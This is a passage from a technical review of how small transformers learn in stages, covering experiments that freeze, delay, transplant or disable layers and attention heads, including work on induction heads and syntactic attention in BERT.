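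A stone has a color, a size, a roundness and a reward, which together allow 108 different stones. The eight stones and the effects of the potions change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model has to work them out from the examples in its input instead of memorizing them.

In the main version of the task, the input shows all 16 transformations that two of the potion pairs can produce, and the model must predict the effect of a potion from the third pair. Without that pair, the cube splits into two squares of four stones each. The correct answer is always in the square that does not contain the starting stone, and the model has to work out how the two squares connect.

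Saha and colleagues split the model's accuracy into three factors:

P(correct) = P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B).

A means that the model picks one of the eight stones in the puzzle, B means that it picks a stone in the correct half of the cube, and C means that it picks the correct stone. A model that has learned only A and guesses the rest is correct 1 × ½ × ¼ = 12.5% of the time.

The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on A within about 100 epochs. Between about epochs 100 and 200, it learned to pick the right stone whenever it had the correct half. It learned to choose the correct half only later, between about epochs 200 and 300. The rewards make this order possible. If the starting stone has the highest reward, 15, its three neighbors on the cube are the only stones with a reward of 1. Two of them are in the starting stone's own half and one is in the other. A model that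 guesses among the three picks the correct half only a third of the time, but it then always has the right stone, because that half contains only one of the three.

To check this explanation, the researchers hid the reward of the starting stone when they tested saved checkpoints. Accuracy on the correct half was then consistently higher than accuracy on the exact stone, so the apparent order of the stages had depended on the shortcut.

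### Freezing every layer at many different times

The model had about two million weights in four transformer layers. Saha and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary runs, froze one of the four layers or the embedding, and continued training everything else with the same settings. Unlike Billa's freezes, these lasted until the end of the run. The researchers tested freezes starting every 10 epochs, from about epoch 10 to epoch 200, with three random seeds, which came to 300 runs for the main task alone.

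They considered a stage complete at the first epoch where its accuracy reached 95% and stayed at least that high for the next three epochs. For stage v, with layer ℓ frozen from epoch t_f, the delay is

Δt_v(ℓ, t_f) = t_v(layer ℓ frozen from epoch t_f) − t_v(control),

where t_v is the epoch at which stage v is complete. If the control completes a stage at epoch 250 and the frozen run at epoch 310, the delay is 60 epochs. Saha and colleagues treated delays of up to 10 epochs as negligible. Because runs with different seeds learn at different speeds, they counted the time of each freeze from the epoch at which the control run completed the first stage.

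Freezing a transformer layer soon after the first stage substantially delayed both later stages, choosing the correct half and picking the exact stone. Later freezes caused shorter delays. The effect was larger for choosing the correct half, which early freezes of several of the layers often delayed by hundreds of epochs or prevented within the 1,000-epoch limit. The delays in picking the exact stone were shorter but still noticeable.

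The researchers use the term *plasticity window* for the period during which a layer must keep learning. They count the window as closed once freezing the layer delays the next stage by no more than 10 epochs. The pathways that Kleinman and colleagues froze had a similar window.

Part of this pattern is inevitable. A frozen run is identical to its control up to the freeze, so freezing a layer after the control has completed a stage cannot delay that stage. Freezing it just before completion will usually have little effect, as in the two-weight model, because the layer has already made most of the necessary change. Every window must therefore close by the end of the stage, and the useful finding is how long before the end it closes. If it closes while the model is still guessing between the two halves, the layer had made the changes needed from it before accuracy began to improve.

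The delay also declined steadily as the freeze moved later. Random variation between runs is less likely to produce that pattern than a single delay.

### Why freezing the embedding did little

Freezing the embedding did not noticeably delay learning to pick the exact stone and had only a limited effect on learning to choose the correct half. This is weak evidence that later learning happens in the transformer layers and not in the embedding, because the embedding is too small to be a well-matched control. The input describes stones and potions using only 19 values (three colors, three sizes, three degrees of roundness, four rewards and six potions), plus a few separators. With vectors of length 256, the embedding has about 5,000 weights, compared with roughly 520,000 in each transformer layer.

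An embedding table this small may also have little left to learn, because even random vectors of length 256 would keep about 20 tokens easy to tell apart. Bogoychev's language model differed because its embedding covered a full vocabulary and also served as the output layer.

The embedding freeze also helps check for selection effects. Saha and colleagues analyzed the runs that had converged earliest. If they chose the controls for their speed, an ordinary repeat would tend to finish later even without a freeze. Freezing the embedding is close to an ordinary repeat, and it didn't noticeably delay the exact-stone stage, so selection probably explains little of the delay that freezing the transformer layers caused in that stage.

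The four transformer layers are the same size, so each is a fair control for the others. Freezing any one of several layers early could cause a long delay, which suggests that the later stages required learning in more than one layer. The clearest contrast was between the transformer layers in general and the embedding. The researchers note that they did not locate the circuits responsible for the stages.

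The same experiment was run on two other kinds of puzzle. In composition, the model sees the effect of each individual potion and must predict the result of two to five potions in a row. In decomposition, it sees only the results of such sequences and must infer the effect of a single potion. Freezing transformer layers caused delays in both, and these layers' windows were often longer than the embedding's. Exceptions included the exact-stone stage of decomposition with sequences of three potions. Including the main task, the experiments total about 4,700 runs.

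### Averaging delays and failures together

When a frozen run never completed a stage, Saha and colleagues recorded its delay as 1,000 epochs and then averaged over the three seeds. With so few seeds, one unfinished run can determine the average. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Freeze begins | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean delay | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 60 | failed (1,000) | 40 | 25 | 355 | 40 |
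| Epoch 70 | 35 | 30 | 20 | 28 | 30 |

The delay barely changed in two of the three seeds, although the mean fell from 355 to 28 epochs, a drop that looks like the sudden end of a plasticity window. A single failed run puts the mean at 333 epochs, far above the tolerance of 10, even if the other two runs finish exactly on time. A mean of 355 could equally come from three runs each delayed by about 355 epochs, which would be a very different result.

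The figure of 1,000 is also arbitrary, because these runs are censored. If the control completes a stage at epoch 250, a run's failure to complete it by epoch 1,000 shows only that the delay exceeds 750 epochs. Reporting the number of failed runs separately from the delays of the runs that completed the stage would avoid both problems.

Failures of frozen runs are also hard to interpret because most unfrozen runs of the main task failed too. Of 54 unfrozen runs with different seeds, weight decay strengths and minimum learning rates, only four (about 7%) completed the final stage. When success depends this much on the settings, a freeze might make a run fail merely by disturbing training. In decomposition with sequences of two potions, all 54 unfrozen runs completed every stage, so a frozen run that fails there is much more likely to have failed because of the freeze.

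The freezes support the claim that the later stages need certain layers to keep learning after the first stage is complete. Saha and colleagues go further and present them as causal evidence that the model learns broad constraints before exact answers. Showing that the first stage must come first would require blocking it and seeing whether the others still appear. Their results also suggest that the order of the later stages is not fixed. In some failed runs with sequences of five potions, the model learned to pick the exact stone from the right group before it could reliably choose the group.

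### A flag without a stable effect, and an effect without a flag

Billa froze the layers that changed most and found no stable effect on later learning. Saha and colleagues found a graded effect of freezing, but they did not choose the layers by measurement. Neither experiment shows that a layer flagged during training is the one whose learning matters most for what the model learns next.

The difference in stability is probably due largely to how the experiments were designed. Each of Saha and colleagues' frozen runs has the same training history as its control until the freeze, so the two have relatively little time to diverge by chance. Billa's freezes began at step 0, so the runs had thousands of steps to diverge before the model learned to add. Billa also unfroze the block after 1,000 steps, giving it a chance to catch up that a permanent freeze would not.

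The two approaches would be easy to combine. Computing RankMe takes about a second per checkpoint in Billa's smallest model, so a researcher could measure it after each of the Alchemy model's four layers and use it to predict which layer has the longest plasticity window. A single correct prediction would be weak evidence, because a random guess would be right one time in four. A prediction that held in most of the nine versions of the Alchemy task would be much harder to attribute to chance.

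## Which parts must be learned first, and does supplying them early remove the wait?

Saha and colleagues showed how long each layer of a small transformer had to keep learning, but not what the other layers needed before they could make progress. One way to test this is to hold one part at its starting weights for a while and then release it. If the other parts make no progress in the meantime, they depend on it. The opposite test is to transplant a trained version of the part into a network that has barely begun to train. If the plateau then disappears, it was caused by the time needed to learn that part. The two tests can rank the same parts in opposite orders, because a part that everything else depends on may be quick to learn.

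### Delaying parts of an induction circuit

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) used delays to study how induction heads form. Their training text imitated the letter statistics of Shakespeare, except that each of a few trigger characters had the same successor throughout a sequence. Both triggers and successors changed from one sequence to the next. If "q" is a trigger, "m" might follow it throughout one sequence and "e" throughout another. The model can predict the successor reliably only by finding an earlier "q" and copying what came next. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted about 95% of the successors correctly, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

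For the delay experiment, Bietti and colleagues simplified the two-layer model so that only three matrices could learn. They left the embeddings and most of the value and output matrices at random values, and merged each layer's query and key matrices into one. The first layer's key-query matrix could learn to attend to the previous character, the second layer's to match the trigger, and the second layer's output matrix to turn the attended character into a prediction. They chose these matrices for their roles in the circuit, without measuring gradients or curvature.

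They froze different combinations of the three matrices for the first 300 steps and tracked what each had learned with a recall score, the share of characters or positions for which a matrix gives its highest score to the correct partner. While the output matrix was frozen, training the key-query matrices achieved nothing. The output matrix learned the correct associations even when both key-query matrices were still random. The output matrix therefore had to be learned first, but accuracy stayed poor until the key-query matrices had learned as well.

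This order follows from the gradients. Before training, attention is spread almost evenly, so the second layer returns an average of all the characters so far, which always includes the right answer. Over many sequences whose answer is "m", the average contains slightly more "m" than usual, which is enough for the output matrix to learn to map "m" to "m".

The second layer's attention has no such signal at first. Suppose that position t, if attended to, would add uₜ to the score of the correct character, and that ū is the average of uₜ over all T positions. With even attention, the rate at which the correct score rises with the attention score sₜ is

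(uₜ − ū) / T.

If the output matrix is random, uₜ is noise, and so is this gradient. Once the output matrix has learned its associations, uₜ is largest at the position of the right answer, and attention can start to move there.

The second layer's key-query matrix was easier to learn with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's was with the second's frozen, though learning both together seemed to work best. The second layer relies on what the first one writes, but even an untrained first layer writes an average of the preceding characters into each position. The trigger makes up a larger share of that average just after it occurs than later on, which gives the second layer a weak signal to match.

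Bietti and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, three gradient steps can build an induction head by training the output matrix, then the second layer's attention, and then the first layer's. The freezing experiments show that starting with attention does not work.

The order may differ in models trained on natural language. In those of Wang and colleagues, the first layer's heads formed first. Knowing the previous token probably helps with many other predictions in ordinary text, so these heads could reduce the loss before the later ones formed. Bietti and colleagues, by contrast, counted only the loss on characters that followed a trigger.

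### Training only three directions

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced the circuit further. Their model reads N pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. It has two attention layers and a final linear layer. Each layer's output is kept in separate coordinates instead of being added to the residual stream.

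With vectors of length 32, this network has 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change them only along 19 fixed directions, so 19 numbers describe the network throughout training. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every step uses the whole data distribution, and that the data look the same after any rotation of the items, labels or positions.

Three of the 19 numbers grew much larger than the rest, and together they form an induction head:

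- α makes each label attend to its own item in the first layer.
- β makes the final item attend, in the second layer, to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

When the researchers retrained the network and let only these three directions change, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than before. The head therefore didn't need the other 16 directions, which may have slowed its formation a little by reducing the same error that the head reduces.

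This experiment froze directions in the weights rather than whole layers, so all three weight matrices kept learning, each along a single line. The result identifies what the network has to learn more precisely than a layer-by-layer freeze could. It doesn't support placing the transition in one layer, though, because the network still had to learn one number in each matrix.

### The part learned first can take almost none of the time

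Muşat and colleagues also proved that γ emerges first, then β, then α. The time until γ emerges grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow with N². Their equations show why. When N is large and the loss is still on its plateau, they reduce approximately to

dγ/dt = (1 − γ)/N
dβ/dt = γ · exp(α) / (2N²)
dα/dt = β · dβ/dt,

where t is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With 100 pairs, γ passes 0.5 at t = 69. By the time it is close to 1, the loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.995, because the network is still averaging everything it has read.

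The third equation gives α = β²/2, so growth in β raises α, which speeds up β. Substituting this into the second equation, with γ = 1, shows that β grows without limit as t approaches 2N²√(π/2), or about 2.5N². The loss therefore falls suddenly at about t = 25,000. Before that, β passes 0.5 at about t = 9,700 and α at about t = 17,200, with almost no effect on the loss.

The table uses the same equations to compare delays with transplants. It gives the approximate time at which the loss falls if one number stays at zero until t = 25,000, or if it starts at its finished value (γ = 1, β = 6 or α = 10). These times come from solving the equations for N = 100, not from training a network.

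| Number | Held at zero until t = 25,000 | Finished from the start |
|---|---|---|
| γ (output) | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| β (second-layer attention) | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| α (first-layer attention) | 36,000 | 160 |

Delaying γ or β postpones the transition by the whole length of the delay, because nothing else can learn without γ and nothing drives the first layer to learn without β. Delaying α postpones it by less than half as much, because β keeps growing in the meantime.

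The transplants give the reverse ranking. Transplanting a finished γ shortens the wait by only about 100 units of time, since the network would have learned it almost at once. Transplanting a finished α removes nearly the whole wait, although α is normally the last of the three to emerge. It gives the second layer a clear signal instead of the faint one it would otherwise have to work with.

A part that must be learned first is therefore not necessarily the bottleneck, the part whose slow learning keeps the network on the plateau. Bietti and colleagues' freezing experiments show that their output matrix had to be learned first, but not that learning it took most of the time. In this closely related circuit, learning the output takes hardly any time.

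### Starting with the finished attention pattern

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, transplanted fully trained parts into a one-layer transformer. The model reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, repeats the first, and then gives the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. For example, if the sequence begins 5, 14, 9, the correct answer begins 5, 2, 6. The model had a single attention head. Gopalani and Hu left out softmax because it can cause small gradients, which they wanted to rule out as an explanation for the plateau.

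In ordinary training, the model quickly learned to copy the first number and then stalled, often repeating the same number. The vectors at different output positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in the same direction).

Gopalani and Hu measured the share of all attention, in absolute value, that went to the numbers needed for each answer. This share rose from near zero to about 0.8 over training, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. They could therefore identify the attention pattern as a possible bottleneck without using gradients or curvature.

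To test this, they copied the final weights of some parts from a finished run into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest from random values.

| Fixed at final values | Plateau | Peak similarity of output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 0.95 |
| Embeddings, attention normalization, queries and keys | No | 0.45 |
| The same, plus attention values and outputs | No | 0.15 |
| MLP | Yes | Still high |
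| Embeddings and output layer | Yes | Still high |

With the finished attention pattern, the network learned much faster and had no plateau. Adding the final value and output matrices made it slightly faster still. The attention transplants also included the final embeddings, but the plateau remained when Gopalani and Hu supplied only the embeddings and the output layer, so the query and key matrices must have made the difference. Those matrices probably depended on the embeddings too, because they had been trained on those particular vectors.

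It is harder to interpret why the trained MLP didn't help. It had learned to process the output of trained embeddings and attention, but in the new network it received the output of randomly initialized ones and couldn't adapt because it was frozen. It might therefore have failed to help even if learning an MLP were the slowest part of training. The attention transplants are better evidence that the MLP was not the bottleneck, because in them a randomly initialized MLP learned its task without a plateau.

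Gopalani and Hu also changed the attention pattern without fixing any weights. From the start of training, they multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant for every output except the first. A factor of 10 made the model learn sooner and kept the similarity of the output vectors below about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 prolonged the plateau. The multiplication also strengthens or weakens the gradients that pass through those positions, so these runs don't show how much of the benefit comes from having the right pattern and how much from learning it faster. The transplants isolate the benefit of having the right pattern because their attention weights were fixed.

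These results show that, at least for this task, the bottleneck is learning where to attend. Gopalani and Hu leave open why this is slow.

### A mature head in an early language model

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) transplanted a single attention head in much larger models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, and tested the models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary".

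Early in training, the models get worse at this choice before they get better. At step 2,000, the 160-million-weight model gave the correct name the higher probability in only 32% of sentences, well below chance, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling. By then some heads already copied the repeated name into the prediction, but the heads that later suppress it were barely active.

Dahiya and Blondin identified the main suppressing head using only the final checkpoint. They replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and chose the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name. In the 160-million-weight model, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the repeated name at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000, when accuracy was recovering.

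They then copied the head's final weights into the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy and left everything else unchanged. The margin in the table is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit, averaged over sentences. A negative margin means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

| Model | Margin, early | With mature head | Margin, finished model | Accuracy, early | With mature head |
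|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 32% | 69% |
| 410 million | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 29% | 89% |
| 1 billion | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 36% | 81% |

Transplanting one mature head closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the early and the finished model. As a control, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight other heads at once, chosen at random after excluding the suppressing head and the 20 heads that most directly favored the correct name. These closed at most 11% of the gap and slightly widened it in the smallest model, so mature weights in general were not enough.

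Multiplying the early head's output by 16 in the smallest model raised accuracy only from 32% to 36%, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the mature one.

The transplant shows that by step 2,000 the rest of the 160-million-weight model could already provide the inputs the head needed and use its output. For many sentences, the model lacked only what the head had yet to learn. But Dahiya and Blondin tested the modified checkpoints without training them further, so the experiment doesn't show how the transplant would have affected later training. The other heads might have adjusted to the transplanted head, or learned less of the task themselves because it had already corrected part of the error.

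The finished models did not necessarily depend on this head. Replacing its output at the final checkpoint reduced the margin considerably, but accuracy stayed at 78%, 90% and 99% in the three models.

### Inserting weights and inserting outputs

Dahiya and Blondin also inserted the mature head's output directly, a method they call an activation graft. They ran the finished model on a sentence, recorded what the head produced, and put that into the early model at the same place. The two methods differ in where the head's input comes from. Write h(W, x) for the output of a head with weights W and input x. Then the early model uses

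- h(W_early, x_early) normally,
- h(W_late, x_early) after a weight transplant,
- h(W_late, x_late) after a graft.

Transplanting a mature head's weights into an early model tests whether they work with the vectors that the early model's lower layers produce. The transplant will fail if those layers have not yet learned to provide some information the head needs. Grafting in the mature head's recorded output can still succeed, because that output already reflects the work of the mature lower layers. The graft tests only whether the rest of the early model can use the output.

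If a graft works and a transplant doesn't, something below the head is probably not ready. If both fail, the layers above the head may be unable to use its output, or the head may need other heads alongside it.

Both worked in this case. The graft raised the margin by 0.58 in the smallest model and 0.75 in the 410-million-weight model, while grafting a different head with similar-sized output changed it by +0.01 and −0.35. The transplants had raised the margin by more, 1.60 and 2.58, so immature inputs do not seem to have held the head back.

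Neither method can replace transplanting weights and then training. Grafting during training would also require running a finished model alongside the new one on every batch and, like a clamp, would stop the head's own weights from learning. Transplanted weights can keep learning, or the experimenter can freeze them, as Gopalani and Hu did.

### Parts that help only in combination

Transplanting a finished part can seem useless because the part is quick to learn, or because it needs another finished part to work with. In the three-number model, a finished γ shortens the wait by less than 1%. If α is finished as well, the loss falls at about t = 110 instead of 160, so the same γ shortens the wait by almost a third.

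*Beyond Embedding Transfer* (Jia, 2026) measured such combinations in grokking. Jia trained one-layer transformers to compute a + b modulo 113 until they generalized, then transplanted their parts into new networks that had to learn 2a + b modulo 113. The parts were the embedding, the output layer and the block between them, which contains the attention and the MLP. All the weights were still trained afterward. Because the size of the weights might affect grokking, Jia rescaled every transplanted matrix to the norm of the random one it replaced.

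The table gives the number of steps until accuracy on held-out sums reached 90% and stayed there, averaged over 12 runs for each combination. Runs that had not succeeded by step 30,000 count as 30,000 steps, so the first two averages are lower bounds.

| Transplanted parts | Successful runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Block | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embedding | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
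| Output layer | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| Embedding and output layer | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| Embedding and block | 12 of 12 | 1,354 |
| Output layer and block | 12 of 12 | 1,158 |
| All three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

The finished block helps when it is transplanted along with another finished part, so testing one part at a time would miss its value. Adding it to a finished embedding cut the average from 4,221 steps to 1,354, and adding it to a finished output layer cut the average from 2,596 to 1,158. The block probably achieves little alone because it has learned to read one particular set of vectors and write another, and a random embedding and output layer don't match those vectors. A similar mismatch can arise when researchers mix the weights of independently trained runs.

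Which parts must be transplanted together can also change with the network's depth. Leaving out the finished embedding while transplanting the other two parts lowered average accuracy over the first 5,000 steps by less than two percentage points in the one-layer network, but by almost 90 points in a two-layer network.

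## When one attention head is disabled, does another take over the transition?

Transplanting a trained head shows what a network can do with it, but not whether the network needs that particular head. Disabling the head tests this. Singh and colleagues trained a small transformer that didn't need any particular head, because any one of eight could learn the task alone, though more slowly than all eight together. In larger models, heads also change roles when none are disabled, which makes it harder to tell whether an intervention caused a function to move.

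### Training with one head at a time

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, each followed by a label, and then one of the two images again. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find where the image appeared earlier and copy the label after it, as an induction head does.

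During a long plateau, the model guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Accuracy then rose to 99.99%. To find the heads responsible, Singh and colleagues measured how much more each second-layer head attended to the correct label than to the wrong one. All eight heads came to attend more to the correct label, and Head 3 did so first and most strongly.

Removing Head 3 from the finished model lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other single head barely lowered it. Yet Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, and Head 2 alone reached 75%. Removing one head at a time would therefore have suggested that Head 3 hardly mattered and that the other seven heads did nothing.

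To find out whether training needed all these heads, the researchers clamped seven of the eight to zero from the first step. They repeated this with a different head left active each time, starting from the same initial weights. Every network learned the task almost perfectly, but the transition came somewhat later than with all eight heads. Its timing depended on which head was active, and it came earliest with head 3. The researchers used plain Adam with a constant learning rate, so neither weight decay nor a learning-rate schedule can explain the delays.

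Seven of these networks trained without Head 3 and still had a transition, so learning in Head 3 wasn't necessary for the transition, although it was enough to produce one. How fast a head learned alone only partly predicted its role in the full network. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest when trained alone. Training Head 3 with any one other head brought the loss curve close to that of the full network, so adding one head recovered most of the speed lost by training Head 3 alone.

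When seven heads are clamped, only the eighth can take over. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues fixed the attention of just one second-layer head and left the other seven free. When the fixed head split its attention equally between the two labels, it was useless for choosing between them. The network did not rely on it, and the other heads learned the task after the usual plateau.

When the fixed head attended only to the wrong label, the network instead learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one, and the loss fell smoothly without a plateau. Because there were only two labels, a head that always attended to the wrong one was as informative as a head that always attended to the right one. A researcher who looked only for new induction heads would have missed this solution.

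### Clamping parts of the circuit

These researchers identified three subcircuits: one in the first layer passes on the previous token, one in a second-layer head matches the repeated image, and one copies the label to the output. To separate the subcircuits, they kept only Head 3 active in the second layer and clamped parts of its circuit to perfect behavior throughout training.

They clamped each part differently. For the first layer, they computed the second layer's attention from a shifted input, in which each context position held the token before it. For matching, they forced Head 3 to attend to the correct label. For copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels as the model's scores for those labels.

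| Clamped | Left to learn | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one first-layer head | Almost everything | Similar to no clamp |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Sharper transition, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a transition of about 50,000 iterations |
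| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth fall, no plateau |

The abrupt change remained as long as the network had to learn at least two subcircuits together. The exact durations are less informative, because the first-layer clamp also made the task slightly easier by keeping the previous token's information separate from the current token's. An ordinary network has to learn to separate them.

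Clamping the previous-token attention of one first-layer head barely changed the timing of the transition, but clamping all eight heads slowed learning severely. The finished model had three previous-token heads. The researchers suspect that some of the other heads help with copying, and that forcing every head into the same role stopped them from doing so.

The slowest part to learn depended on the data. More kinds of characters slowed only the learning of matching, while more labels slowed only the learning of copying. In the three-number model of an induction head, by contrast, learning the output took hardly any time. Both models perform the same kind of lookup but differed in what was slow to learn, so the bottleneck on one dataset may not be the bottleneck on another.

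Singh and colleagues clamped activations because fixing weights gave inconsistent results. When they fixed the first layer at its final weights from a run with the same initialization, the second layer learned much faster than it did with final first layers from two other initializations. All three first layers could pass on the previous token, but they wrote it in different directions of the residual stream. A substitute head also has to learn which directions the earlier heads write in.

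### Telling relocation from delay

If a researcher temporarily disables a head and the transition is delayed, the original head may have learned its function late, or another head may have taken over. The total loss curve may look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to score every head at every checkpoint in both the altered run and the control run.

For induction heads, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a standard score for prefix matching, averaged over a sequence of N tokens that the model reads twice:

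score = (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1,

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. In the sequence A B C D A B C D, for example, the second A is at position 5, and the score counts its attention to position 2, which holds B.

A frozen head needs a score too, because it may still come to perform the function as earlier layers change. A head clamped to zero can't, so if the transition happens while it is still clamped, other parts of the model must be producing it.

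A high score shows where a head attends but not whether the model relies on that head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The two groups had few heads in common, but each scored fairly high on the other's measure. The next step is to test reliance directly by disabling, in both runs, the heads that appear to have taken over. The numbers in this example are invented.

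| Head | Score, control run | Score, head A disabled | Accuracy lost on removal, control run | Accuracy lost on removal, head A disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | – | 40 points | – |
| B | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1 point | 38 points |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 points | 3 points |

Head B has taken over, because the altered network depends on it and the control network does not. Head C looks like an induction head in both runs but does not differ between them. Retraining with both A and B disabled would test whether B was also needed for the transition to happen when it did. If the transition then happens at the same time as it did with only A disabled, a third part of the network can replace B just as quickly.

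Removing heads one at a time can fail to reveal which ones have taken over the transition, as it did for most of the heads in the Omniglot model. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing one induction head had little effect on a pattern-recognition task, but removing three or more cut recall by about 75%. Even removing several heads may not be enough. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models, which eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit the models got from repeated text.

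Control heads must also not perform the function being tested. In the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found a group of 443 heads, out of 1,024, whose removal eliminated 97.1% of the benefit. Removing the same number of the remaining heads eliminated 2.9%. But removing a control set matched by layer eliminated 90.5%, because half of its heads belonged to the original group.

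### Rival circuits in a three-layer model

A transformer with three layers of one head each can form three different induction circuits. A circuit needs one head that attends to the previous token and a later head that does the matching, so it can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied which of these circuits the model learns. They varied the initial strength of the connections from layer 1 to layer 2 and from layer 2 to layer 3, but did not disable any heads.

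The initial values determined which circuit won, but not simply by making one circuit stronger at the start. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own connection started out strong. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong connection between layers 1 and 2, even though it does not use that connection. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both of these connections to be strong.

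Musat and colleagues suggest that some circuits cooperate while others compete. Layer 1 attends to the previous token in both the circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the circuit in layers 1 and 3, so learning in either one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both. For example, it needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs the same layer to match. A strong connection between layers 2 and 3 may therefore help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by holding back the circuit in layers 1 and 3.

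Disabling any one layer should leave exactly one of the three circuits possible, so the transition should still happen, perhaps late. Disabling any two layers should prevent it. Unlike the two paths in the earlier example, these circuits share layers. If the circuit in layers 1 and 2 would normally form, disabling layer 1 should force layer 2 to switch from matching to attending to the previous token. A search for the substitute should therefore score every head for both roles, including heads from the original circuit.

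Circuits can also compete with memorization. In a two-layer model, Musat and colleagues found that the network first memorized which token usually follows another. They proved that a fully learned memorized association multiplies the gradient for the induction circuit by approximately

f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v,

where f_r is the share of questions about rare tokens, which the network cannot memorize, and f_v is the share of the remaining questions whose answer differs from the usual one. If these shares are 20% and 10%, the induction circuit receives only 28% of its original gradient. Disabling the memorized association should therefore make the induction head form sooner.

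### Suppressing a pattern in every head

When an experimenter disables one head, another can learn the same attention pattern. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) prevented this by penalizing a pattern wherever it appeared. They trained BERT, a 12-layer model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, its loss dropped steeply. At the start of this drop, some heads abruptly began to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The model's grasp of grammar improved shortly afterward.

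To test whether this syntactic attention mattered, the researchers changed the loss to

L = L_prediction + λ · Σ γ(i, j),

where the sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention, and a negative λ encourages it. The weights all remained free to learn. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. BLiMP measures how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 0.50.

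| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, the loss began its steep fall much earlier, at about step 6,000, but ended higher. The usual jumps in syntactic attention and grammar did not clearly appear. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The BLiMP results support a weaker claim, because the model still scored 0.67, well above chance. It apparently learned much of the same grammar in another way.

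The replacement seems to have relied on words from farther away. Around the time of the early drop, the suppressed model began to improve at predicting hidden words from long stretches of text, and only later from shorter ones. The distance between two words was also a weaker predictor of the attention weight between them. This evidence is indirect, since attention weights don't reliably show which words a model uses.

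After a brief suppression, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual once the penalty ended. Suppressing it for 3,000 steps also lowered the loss slightly, but this gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose that duration because it gave the lowest loss, and the advantage faded with longer training. After a long suppression, the jump in syntactic attention never came. Results were worst when the penalty ended around step 6,000, during the alternative transition.

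Across 25 BERT models trained from different seeds, the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammatical ability, so observation alone would have missed the connection between them. Penalizing syntactic attention revealed it, although the penalty may also have affected other patterns that usually accompany syntactic attention.

### Heads that change roles without intervention

A function can also move to other heads in an ordinary training run. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three language models that each use about a billion weights per token. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its attention to the relevant token was at least 50 times what it would be under uniform attention.

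The overlap between the first circuit and the final one, measured as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, the first circuit had one head, which stayed while two more joined. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also dropped out. One OLMoE head fell from 165 times the uniform level to 3 times. The final circuits had only a few heads and Xu had one run per model, so the exact overlaps could easily differ in another run.

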